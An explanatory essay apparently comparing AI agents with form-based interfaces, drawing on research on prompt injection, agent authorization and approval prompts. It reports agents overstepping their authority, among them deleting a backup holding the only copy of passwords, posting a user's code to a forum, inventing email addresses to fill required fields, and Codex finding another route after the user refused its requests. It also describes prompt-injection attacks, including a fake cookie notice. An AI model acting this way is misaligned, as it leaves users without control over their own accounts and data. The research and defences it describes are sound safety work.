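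But a form that accepts any email address would be badly designed. Many sites' recovery pages offer only to send the link to the address on file. On those pages A(s) contains only addresses that belong to the account, so a missing check does no harm as long as people use only the options on the page. If Instagram's older pages worked this way, most people could not have reached the bug until the assistant let them name an address of their own. This is a guess, because neither the letter nor the notice to users gives the age of the bug.

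According to Android Authority, some developers claimed that Meta at first removed only the "Get Support" button and left the server's entry points open. If this unconfirmed claim is true, attackers could have bypassed the chat by sending requests directly to the server.

Human support staff fall for impostors too, as the security researcher Ian Goldin told Krebs on Security (2026), though The Next Web blames automation and argues that a human agent would have verified the person's identity before making the change. Having the server refuse unknown addresses is safer than relying on staff to be suspicious, because then nobody can talk a clerk or a model into using such an address.

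The programmer Simon Willison blames a design decision, and in *1st June 2026* (Willison, 2026) he advises companies not to connect a support bot to anything that allows a complete account takeover in one go. This is compatible with Meta's explanation, and Meta could have made that decision differently even without knowing about the bug. If the reset tool had accepted only the account as input, the server would have looked up the email address itself, and no request could have sent the link anywhere else. However, that tool would be useless to people who have also lost their old email address, and they are among those who most need help. They would need some other way to prove their identity, and the server would have to send nothing until they had done so.

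### Text that acts as an instruction

Willison also remarks that the Instagram case hardly counts as prompt injection, an attack in which someone writes text that makes a model follow instructions it should not. Strangers asked the assistant directly for something and got it. Prompt injection is harder to prevent when the instructions are in a web page, email or document that an agent reads while working for someone else. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this indirect prompt injection and describes it as a major obstacle to using agents safely.

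Forms don't have this weakness. If a hotel's description includes the words "cancel all other bookings", the travel site displays them and the traveller's buttons don't change, because A(s) depends on the site's program, not on the text it displays. Careless websites have sometimes run visitors' text as code, and developers deal with this by keeping text and code apart. A similar separation is much harder to achieve for a language model, which receives the traveller's request and the hotel's description as text in the same conversation.

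*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why an agent can't simply ignore instructions in what it reads. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. In the list, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be posted to Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Both sets of instructions came by email, but the user wants the agent to follow only Alice's. An unprotected agent may follow both, and the user may never notice because the summary is posted as expected.

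How often such attacks succeed depends heavily on the model. AgentDojo is a set of simulated email, banking, travel and chat tasks with attacks planted in the data. When Shi and colleagues ran an agent on GPT-4o with no defence, 39.9 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Peters-Gill and colleagues later adapted these tasks for teams of agents and tried 949 attacks on each model. The success rate was 36.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. They warn that the zero does not show GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large trial had some success against every leading model.

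### Rules that ordinary code enforces

A model that usually resists an attack offers a weaker guarantee than a server that refuses a forbidden request every time. Several defences therefore put ordinary code between the model and its tools. They follow the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the powers its task requires.

Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, checks every tool call against a list of rules called a policy. A rule might allow the agent to send Slack messages, but only to Alice. If policy P permits a call c, the code passes it on unchanged, written P(c) = c. Otherwise it blocks the call and usually returns an error message. The calls that the agent can make at that moment are therefore

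A(P) = { c | P(c) = c }.

This is again a bounded set of actions, but it is defined for one task rather than for everyone who uses the software. The set may still be too large to list, because a Slack message can contain any text, but code can check whether a given call belongs to it.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Since hostile text could influence those proposals, a separate program compares the old policy, P, with the new one, P′. If the new policy adds no permissions, so that A(P′) ⊆ A(P), it takes effect at once. Any other change needs approval. When working on Alice's to-do list, the agent needs approval to start reading emails and posting to Slack, but not to restrict Slack messages to a single recipient. It would also need approval to add email forwarding.

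In tests with AgentDojo, only 6 per cent of policy changes needed approval. For their main results, Shi and colleagues approved those changes automatically, to imitate a careless user, and the attack success rate still fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. But that person was reviewing policies for an experiment, and people who see approval prompts all day may be less careful.

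Progent protects only against calls that the policy rules out. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies and do not cover attacks on the agent's written answers. Shi and colleagues also assume that the user is honest, but the people who asked for Instagram links were the attackers. They acknowledge that an ambiguous request can produce an overly broad policy. For example, "Cancel my Lisbon hotel" could easily lead to a rule that allows the agent to cancel either booking.

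CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how the agent plans by dividing the work between two models, as Willison had proposed earlier. One receives the user's request but no outside data, and writes a short program for the whole task before the agent reads anything. The other reads emails and web pages but cannot call tools. Ordinary code then runs the program, tracks which values came from outside and can apply rules to them before each tool call. An email can affect which branch of the program runs but cannot add one, just as text on a form cannot add a button.

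The drawback is that the planner has to work out every step in advance. CaMeL is poorly suited to Alice's to-do list because the steps are in an email that the planner has no access to. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to an undefended agent's, but Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a substantial loss in performance when they used CaMeL in teams of agents.

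| Defence | Attacks that succeeded without and with it | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, on AgentDojo | 39.9% and 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent, on ASB, another set of simulated attacks | 70.3% and 3.9% | Little change |
| CaMeL in each agent of a team, average of five models | 12.9% and 0.2% | Success rate 21.6 points lower on a separate set of professional tasks, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models |

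The rows come from tests with different models and tasks, so they don't show which defence is better. In each of the few attacks that got past CaMeL, one agent copied outside text into its message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues then gave instructions and data separate fields and had the code reject any instruction that contained outside data. After that, none of the attacks succeeded, but the change lowered usefulness by another 3.2 points on average.

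For computer-use agents, the protection is weaker and requires longer plans. Shi and colleagues state that Progent cannot yet cover agents that click on screens. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to these agents by having the planner write fallbacks for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. The plans contained 41.1 tool calls on average, compared with 4.9 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on a test of everyday computer tasks. Attackers could not add instructions to its plan, but they could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the agent clicked it while following a step the planner had written. A rule about tool calls doesn't help much against this attack, because clicking a real notice and clicking a fake one are the same kind of call.

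### What people gain from an open request

These losses are hard to avoid because menus don't cover everything people need. Meta's *Customer support* page tells users to "just chat naturally" about their problem. People locked out of an account have good reason to want that, because they may not know whether they need the page for a forgotten password, a stolen account or a lost phone. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog's complaint that recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. Meta reports that most people who gave feedback on the assistant had a positive experience, but this is the company's own figure and leaves out people who gave none.

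An open request also lets people combine actions that designers put on separate pages. The traveller could write, "Cancel whichever Lisbon hotel is free to cancel, and tell the other one I'll arrive after ten." A travel site is unlikely to have a button for that, but an agent can do it with one narrow tool for cancelling and another for writing to hotels. This request is also safer than her original one, because it includes a condition that the agent can check against the site's records. Similarly, a banking agent could send €40 to each of two friends by using the ordinary payment tool twice, and the bank's server could still apply the usual limits to each transfer.

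Combining narrow tools doesn't help when the needed action is missing, as it was at Citibank. An agent would have understood what the staff wanted, but if its payment tool had the same three boxes as the screen, it would have had to work out which to tick from the same manual. A tool that could write any entry into the bank's accounts would have avoided this problem, but a mistake with it could have moved any other money the bank held.

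## Do agents keep to what they were asked to do?

An agent with general tools can do far more than any one task requires, so the user's request has to set the limits of the task. In a graphical interface, the form set most of those limits. A person who cancels a booking on a travel site settles four things without thinking about them, but a one-sentence request to an agent can leave any of them unspecified.

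| What has to be settled | On the travel site | In a sentence to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which object | She clicks one row in a list | "Cancel my Lisbon hotel" fits two bookings |
| How many | One press cancels one booking | "Clear my Lisbon bookings" may or may not include the airport transfer |
| Until when | The site acts once, when she presses the button | "Keep those dates free" has no end |
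| What to leave alone | Anything without a button on the page stays as it is | Whatever she mentions, plus whatever the agent infers |

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and its context together do not determine a single course of action. The same request can therefore be underspecified for one person but not for another. "Cancel my Lisbon hotel" would be clear if the traveller had only one hotel booking there.

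*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a word processor task with the instruction "Make Times New Roman the default Font." GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, which was a reasonable reading, but the test required a change for all future documents. A person using the menus would have had to choose between the two settings.

### Required fields and guesses

Besides requiring an answer, a form can force the answer to be definite. *MobileGym* (2026), a simulated phone for testing agents, has them enter their answers in a form for this reason. A number field accepts only one number, so an agent can't answer "33 or 34", and a choice field accepts only one option. Validation then rejects values that make no sense, such as a check-out date before the check-in date.

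When an agent fills in the form, it still enters a definite value, but that value may be a guess. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents forms with a required field that the user's notes did not cover. In a job application, three of the six models made up a plausible email address in every run. In other tasks, such as returning a purchase, agents often took the missing detail from records that the user had not offered them. The researchers suspect that agents invent email addresses because the format is easy to guess, unlike that of an order number. They counted the invented addresses as failures, but a website that checks only the format would accept them.

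Agents sometimes guess even when the user has given a value. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), which tested computer-use agents on tasks for blind users, found that agents told to set custom margins sometimes picked the "Normal" or "Narrow" preset instead. Such errors made up 11.4 per cent of GPT-5's failures.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what people leave out of their questions to an agent. The team collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that searches the literature and writes reports. In 176 cases, the researcher's final question contained something that the first version lacked. The additions included a limit such as a period or place in 45 per cent of these cases, a precise technical term in 37 per cent, and a preference about the answer in 33 per cent. Three people are a small sample, but the team then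 removed the same kinds of detail from hundreds of test questions. The agents' citations were about as reliable as before, but their reports met the original need less well, and it is hard for a reader to notice that a well-sourced report answers a slightly different question.

### Which missing detail matters most

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each kind of gap separately. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project. The versions combined four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about the object, and two settings, one where a mistake would be contained and one where it would spread to other people. The computer environment and the correct action stayed the same. The table covers only runs in which the agent acted.

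| What the instruction varied | Correct action and nothing more | Action on a wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| Object: from an exact name to a phrase like "the old one" | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% |
| Action: from explicit to vague | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% |
| Setting: from contained to shared | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% |

Requests that didn't make clear which object to act on caused by far the most problems. A list of clickable rows prevents this ambiguity because the user selects the object directly. The danger of the setting made almost no difference, as agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs in the contained setting and 64.0 per cent in the shared one.

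Agents also asked more questions as the object became less clear, but hardly more when the stakes rose. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent can ask about a missing object ("Which of these three?"), but danger alone leaves no particular fact to ask about. By contrast, designers put confirmation screens before serious steps, whether or not anything is unclear.

The agents ran on mostly small models with approval prompts switched off, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rates. The harness also affected how often agents asked questions. With the same model, agents asked a question in 31.8 per cent of runs in one harness and 10.5 per cent in another, possibly because only the first had a dedicated tool for asking.

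### When agents ask

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave each of three models 100 underspecified office tasks and a tool for asking questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, by which time an agent may already have changed something. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes this reluctance to training, which mostly teaches models to answer questions rather than to judge when they need to ask one.

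Asking about everything isn't the solution either, because it wastes the time that the agent was supposed to save. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, therefore scored two things. Recall (R) is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolved, and precision (P) is the share of its questions that addressed a real gap. They combined the two as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

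An agent might ask 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolve four of five gaps. Its recall would be 80 per cent but its precision 8 per cent, giving a score of 14.5 per cent.

The benchmark has 300 programming and database tasks, each missing three to five pieces of information that an agent cannot guess. Four leading models of early 2026 solved 86–91 per cent of the database tasks when given all the information, and 5–39 per cent when they had to notice what was missing and ask a simulated expert for it. On the programming tasks, their success rate fell from 67–85 per cent to 1–9 per cent.

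The gaps were hard to see in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11 per cent when it had only the task description. A form makes gaps easier to see, because its designer has already worked out what the task requires and the empty fields are visible from the start.

More recent models still often ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 computer tasks. When simulated users put the tasks in their own words, average completion fell from 69 to 44 per cent. Only 24 per cent of the agents' 609 questions concerned something the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not improve its completion rate.

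In 60 per cent of the cases where the rephrased task scored lower, the agent attempted a requirement that the user had mentioned but got it wrong. Unmentioned requirements were the sole cause in only 17 per cent. A complete form would not have prevented most of these failures, although the users were simulated and real ones may leave out different things.

### Training agents to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that instructing a model to ask is not enough, because the models they tried either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. Training works better, as in *CLEAT* (2026), where the agent asked about 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases, including clear instructions.

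Microsoft's Fara-1.5, a family of small computer-use agents, comes closest to restoring the decision that a form forces on the user. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by whether the user has permitted the irreversible step, given all the details of the task, and given all the personal information it requires. This produces eight cases, each with a prescribed behaviour. If a user asks only for a flight, the agent should ask for the information each required field needs, fill it in, and get permission before submitting. If the request includes everything, including the words "Submit it", the agent should go ahead without pausing. The researchers discarded any training example in which an agent continued without approval when it should have stopped to ask.

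This method turns the website's required fields into questions for the user. It should work well for the traveller's choice between a refund and credit. It may help less with her two hotels, because a list of bookings has no empty field to alert the agent that something is missing. The published benchmark tests used a canned reply in place of a user, so the success rates don't measure how well the questions work with people.

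### Limits that nobody wrote down

Users rarely list what an agent should leave alone. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one was an old-looking backup that contained the only copy of some important passwords. Three of the four deleted the backup.

Stating the limits of a task can help an agent stay within them. On 76 tasks, the researchers compared instructions that included a written statement of scope with the same instructions without it. Removing the statement raised the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped from 0 to 17.1 per cent with one model and from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent with another. But across the full set of 500 more varied tasks, the increase for the first model was only 2.6 percentage points, so a sentence about scope is not a dependable safeguard.

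The harness made a larger difference. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, depending on the model. The other three products, which let the agent carry on, overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 per cent of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1 per cent in OpenHands. OpenHands completed about as many tasks as the others, so its lower rates did not come from doing less work.

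### AuthorizationBench

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthorizationBench, the broadest test of whether agents stay within their authority. It is based on 44 real cases of agents that exceeded their authority, taken from forums, social media, news reports, policy documents and research. The researchers turned each case into a task that an agent could carry out in a sandbox, an isolated copy of ordinary services such as email. They then created 286 tasks in ten areas of life and work by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent.

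Each task has an "authorization contract" with three parts, written

A = (I, C, O).

Each task has a user instruction, a set of completion criteria, and a set of actions the user has not authorized. A run completes the task if it meets at least one of the criteria, and it oversteps if it includes at least one of the unauthorized actions. These are judged independently, so a run can do both. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent posts some of the user's sensitive code in a reply there, then reports the correct fix. It has completed the task but overstepped, because nobody allowed it to post from the user's account.

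Zhang and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort, which sets how much a model works through before it acts. Each of the 24 configurations had 286 runs, for a total of 6,864. Agents overstepped their authority in 1,315 runs, or 19.2 per cent. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Configurations that completed more tasks were no more likely to stay within their authority.

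| Comparison | Runs that overstepped |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressure or malicious text (87 matched pairs of tasks) | 23.5% or 17.6% |
| Forbidden action harmless or directly harmful (91 matched pairs) | 20.8% or 17.9%, not a statistically significant difference |
| Agent did not consult the user before finishing, or did | 21.6% or 14.0% |

Reasoning had almost no effect on average because it moved the rate in opposite directions for different models. More reasoning effort lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 17.0 to 13.9 per cent but raised it for Claude Sonnet 5 from 16.2 to 19.6 per cent. Thinking for longer may help a model notice a limit, but it may also lead the model to find more things to do.

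Agents strayed from what they were asked to do more often under ordinary pressures than in response to planted instructions or forged approvals. These pressures include a vague instruction, a similar item next to the one the user meant, and a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. A likely reason is that developers have trained models to resist hostile text, which these situations don't contain. Defences against prompt injection would therefore leave much of this problem unsolved.

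### What the 19.2 per cent measures

Zhang and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed what the user authorised in one of them. They based the tasks on known failures and built pressure to overstep into every one, so the tasks are not a sample of everyday requests. They also deliberately left every forbidden action possible in the sandbox. That was the right way to test whether agents hold back by themselves, but in a real product a narrow tool or a server-side check would have blocked some of these actions.

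Other features of the test lower the figure. The judge counted only the forbidden actions listed in the contract. A single run also misses some failures. When the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3 per cent of the combinations of task and configuration.

The figure also depends on who decided what the agent was authorised to do. A language model drafted each contract from the reported case, and another model checked it. Two annotators then reviewed 35 of the 286 tasks, and one person checked the automatic judge's verdicts on 100 runs and agreed with 97. In one of the disagreements, a musician had told an agent to send a booking agent the dates of some shows, and it also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The human checker considered the extra details unauthorised, while the judge classed them as useful context.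 Reasonable users could disagree about this too, but no users took part in these decisions.

The link between consulting the user and overstepping less is a correlation. It held for every model and remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but they did not randomly assign agents to ask or stay silent. Agents that read instructions carefully may both ask more and overstep less, and some tasks may make the limit easier to notice. In 313 runs the agent both asked the user a question and overstepped, and in 68.4 per cent of these it asked only after it had first overstepped.

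The simulated user also refused every forbidden action that an agent proposed. Real people get tired, misread requests and approve things they would rather have refused, so the benefit of asking them could be smaller.

### Is harmless overreach a failure?

Zhang and colleagues begin their paper with Emily, who asks her agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. Emily checks the deleted messages and finds only promotions. Many people would call this good service because they value assistants who do useful things without being told. An agent that never went beyond the literal request would have to ask about every small step. Someone who asks for a dinner reservation presumably doesn't mind the agent checking their calendar first.

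*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) includes less obvious cases, where what the agent does could be either helpful or unwelcome, such as phoning the airport unasked or reading the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget.

Zhang and colleagues argue that exceeding authority is a failure even when it does no damage. They compare the user and the agent to a principal and agent in law, where the agent has a basic duty to stay within the authority granted, whatever the outcome. They also argue that overstepping weakens the user's control and trust, and that at work the user may have to answer for what the agent did. Of the runs in which an agent overstepped, 36.6 per cent came from tasks where the forbidden action caused no direct harm, and a test that counted only damage would have passed them.

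The claim about trust is plausible, but the benchmark measured what agents did, not how users felt about it. Its comparison of harmful and harmless actions gives a better reason for concern. Most of the models overstepped about as often when the action would do harm as when it wouldn't, and only Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly held back more from harmful actions. Danger also made little difference in the maintenance tasks. Users could reasonably welcome the initiative if agents overstepped only when it was safe, but for now, users who tolerate harmless overreach are likely to get harmful overreach too.

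Emily had to check afterwards to learn that the deleted messages were unimportant. She had asked for suggestions, so the agent could have listed those messages instead of deleting them and been just as useful. If she had wanted it to delete them, she could have added "and delete any promotions".

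## Do approval prompts replace the confirmation screen?

When a customer presses "Cancel booking" on a travel site, she has chosen the action herself and knows which hotel she meant, so she only has to check the name on the confirmation screen. An approval prompt can look identical, but the agent chose the action, and she has to judge its choice. That is still easy if the prompt names the hotel, the dates and the charge. If the prompt is for sending a file called report.csv, she has to work out what is in the file, how it got there and whether sending it belongs to the task.

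Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approval prompts make the person who wants a task done also oversee the agent. That person must judge each step as an expert would while keeping track of the plan and everything the agent has already done. They think current agents give people very little help with this. Their position paper reports no experiment of its own, but other researchers have measured how well people review an agent's choices.

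### A spoken confirmation that nobody gave

An early example involves Alexa, the assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers. In May 2018 a woman near Portland, Oregon, got a call from one of her husband's employees in Seattle. He had received recordings of conversations in her house, and he told her to unplug her Alexa devices immediately.

Pullen (2018), in *Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her Conversation*, quotes Amazon's explanation that the device misheard four times in a row. It activated when a background word sounded like "Alexa", then took the talk that followed as a request to send a message. It asked aloud, "To whom?" and matched more background talk to a name in the contact list. Finally, it asked whether that name was right and interpreted something else in the conversation as "right".

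Amazon called the problem very rare, and it probably was. But the four errors were less coincidental than they seem, because they had a common cause. People near the speaker were talking about something else, and were still talking when it asked for confirmation. The same speech recognition that had misheard the request also processed the answer. A tap on a phone would have been a much better check, because background conversation could not have triggered it.

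The question was also too narrow. It included the contact's name, but nothing in Amazon's account suggests that it mentioned a recording of a private conversation. Amazon had designed it for a person who had just asked to send a message and only needed to check the recipient. Nobody in the house had asked to send one, so the family would have had to review the smart speaker's decision to send it, and they apparently didn't notice the question.

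### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

A click on an approval prompt is at least unambiguous. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, August 2026) tests how much protection such clicks give. The analysis covers 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent dealt with email, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up afterwards. The agent proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

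Participants worked with one of three permission designs. In the first, they allowed or refused every action. In the second, a language model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. In the third, participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

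| Permission design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent on decisions and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). This may be surprising, since people write rules calmly and in advance. The group with standing rules also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules saved some time over approving every action, but the saving was too small to be statistically reliable.

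The main reason is that participants set most of the rules to "ask" (114 of 140, with 16 set to "never" and 10 to "allow"). Most decisions therefore came back to them as prompts during the day, and they approved two thirds of the overreach they saw there. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and only 15 had run automatically under an "allow" rule.

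It is less clear why these participants approved so much more than the people who saw every action and allowed 40 per cent of the overreach. Perhaps they felt that their rules had already filtered the actions. Some of the gap in approvals comes from selection, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. But selection can't explain the weaker overall protection, because the count of blocked actions includes those the "never" rules stopped. The experiment compared whole designs, so it can't isolate the cause.

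One could also object that an approved action isn't overreach at all. If the agent asks to buy travel insurance and the user says yes, the user has widened the scope of the task. This seems right for some of the seven actions. All 31 rule-writers who saw a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved it, as did 88 per cent of those who approved every action, and it is hard to call so many people mistaken. But Yan had asked participants beforehand how an agent should handle various actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer later saw a prompt for an overreach action they had said the agent should never take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details, or they may have clicked without thinking much. The data don't show which.

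The private information category shows how "ask" can weaken protection. Both actions in it were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking anything useful, but 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". Keeping the decision open was sensible, since they couldn't know what would come up that day. But it meant that the agent could read their private messages after one careless click, and 17 of the 23 let it. Participants reported a high degree of control in all three designs, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well someone is protected.

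The simulated day took about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at stake. Participants might have been stricter with their own bank accounts. The recruitment was also flawed, because Yan added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. The original random sample showed a larger gap of 25.0 points, but only 16 people in it had written rules.

Even a "never" rule depends on software that recognises what each tool does. Yan built a program that used a language model to categorise tools by their names and descriptions, although the experiment used fixed categories. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have covered.

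### Showing where an action leads

Yan's prompts described every action in plain words, but for some actions an accurate description of the next step is not enough. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send email and the file name is unremarkable. The problem is in how the agent made the file, several steps earlier.

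In a November 2026 study, researchers tested whether a better approval prompt would help people notice requests that broke the user's stated restrictions. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned each to one of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total), half about legitimate requests and half about requests that broke the restrictions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
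|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well, such as the file and the recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The interface in the last row is the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's instruction, lists the exact file and recipient, and states the combined effect in a sentence or two. In the invoice example, the user would read that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The ledger highlights the earlier steps that support this statement so the user can check them. It doesn't label the action a violation and contains no fact missing from the log, so comparing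 the last two rows is a fair test of the effect of arrangement alone.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of arranging it around the consequence is uncertain. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log, a difference of 7.9 points after adjustment. The 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals with the ledger to 3.8 points more, so the rearrangement may have had no effect. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log. For violations that depended on a link across several steps, where a summary ought to help most, people approved 7 of 30 requests with each interface.

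The better prompts also had drawbacks. Participants took twice as long to make a decision with the ledger as with the conventional prompt, and they found the work much more demanding, averaging 43.0 against 27.3 on a standard workload questionnaire. They also refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests, compared with 10 with the conventional prompt.

Those refusals would matter more outside the study, where far fewer than half of an agent's requests are unsafe. Suppose that 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people behave exactly as they did in the experiment. With the ledger, they would refuse about three more unsafe requests and about 58 more legitimate ones than with the conventional prompt. If unsafe requests were rare, though, people would probably refuse a smaller share of both kinds.

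The ledger also depends on how accurately the monitoring software traces where each file came from. In tests without participants, that software detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. Software that can recognise a violation well enough to explain it to the user can often block it too. When Hossain and colleagues let theirs block actions by itself, the share of runs in which one agent caused an unsafe effect fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent, and the agent completed only slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

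### Approval fatigue

The participants in these experiments saw at most 18 prompts. People who work with an agent all day can see hundreds, and many stop paying attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. Browser warnings produced the same habituation, but an agent can generate prompts much faster than a browser encounters faulty websites.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports some of the largest measurements of how people respond to approval prompts. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. That alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the actions were probably fine. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. People may read a plan because it comes once, at the start, and describes the work in terms they care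 about.

Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on programming tasks. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and unsafe, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

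The company published these results to justify replacing most prompts with that classifier, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a dangerous command could not damage anything they owned. And people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so fatigue may not explain all of the decline over a session. Still, 13.6 per cent is far below the 45 per cent of unsafe requests that people refused with the conventional prompt in the invoice study. A likely explanation is that those volunteers only had to review requests, while the testers were trying to finish some programming.

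For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they handle prompts in their own work. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. Because the respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, people may actually review requests less carefully than these figures suggest. One interviewee complained that careful review removes the benefit of an agent "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

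People still distinguish between requests. About 77 per cent of respondents said they look more closely when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if a harmful action looks risky or out of place, and the request to send report.csv to the auditor does not.

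Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because people approve out of tiredness or under pressure to deliver. An agent that treated repeated, hurried approvals as standing permission would be learning from the moments when its user paid least attention. Mitchell and colleagues worry that careless approvals could also teach a model that careless actions are acceptable, since companies commonly use human feedback to improve their models.

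Refusals can be unclear too. On a confirmation screen, "No" leaves the booking in place and nothing more happens, but an agent whose request is refused usually looks for another way to finish the task. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether this respected the refusals. A user who refuses may mean "don't open my passwords file" or "don't do anything that needs my password", but most prompts have the same button for both.

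### What experienced users do instead

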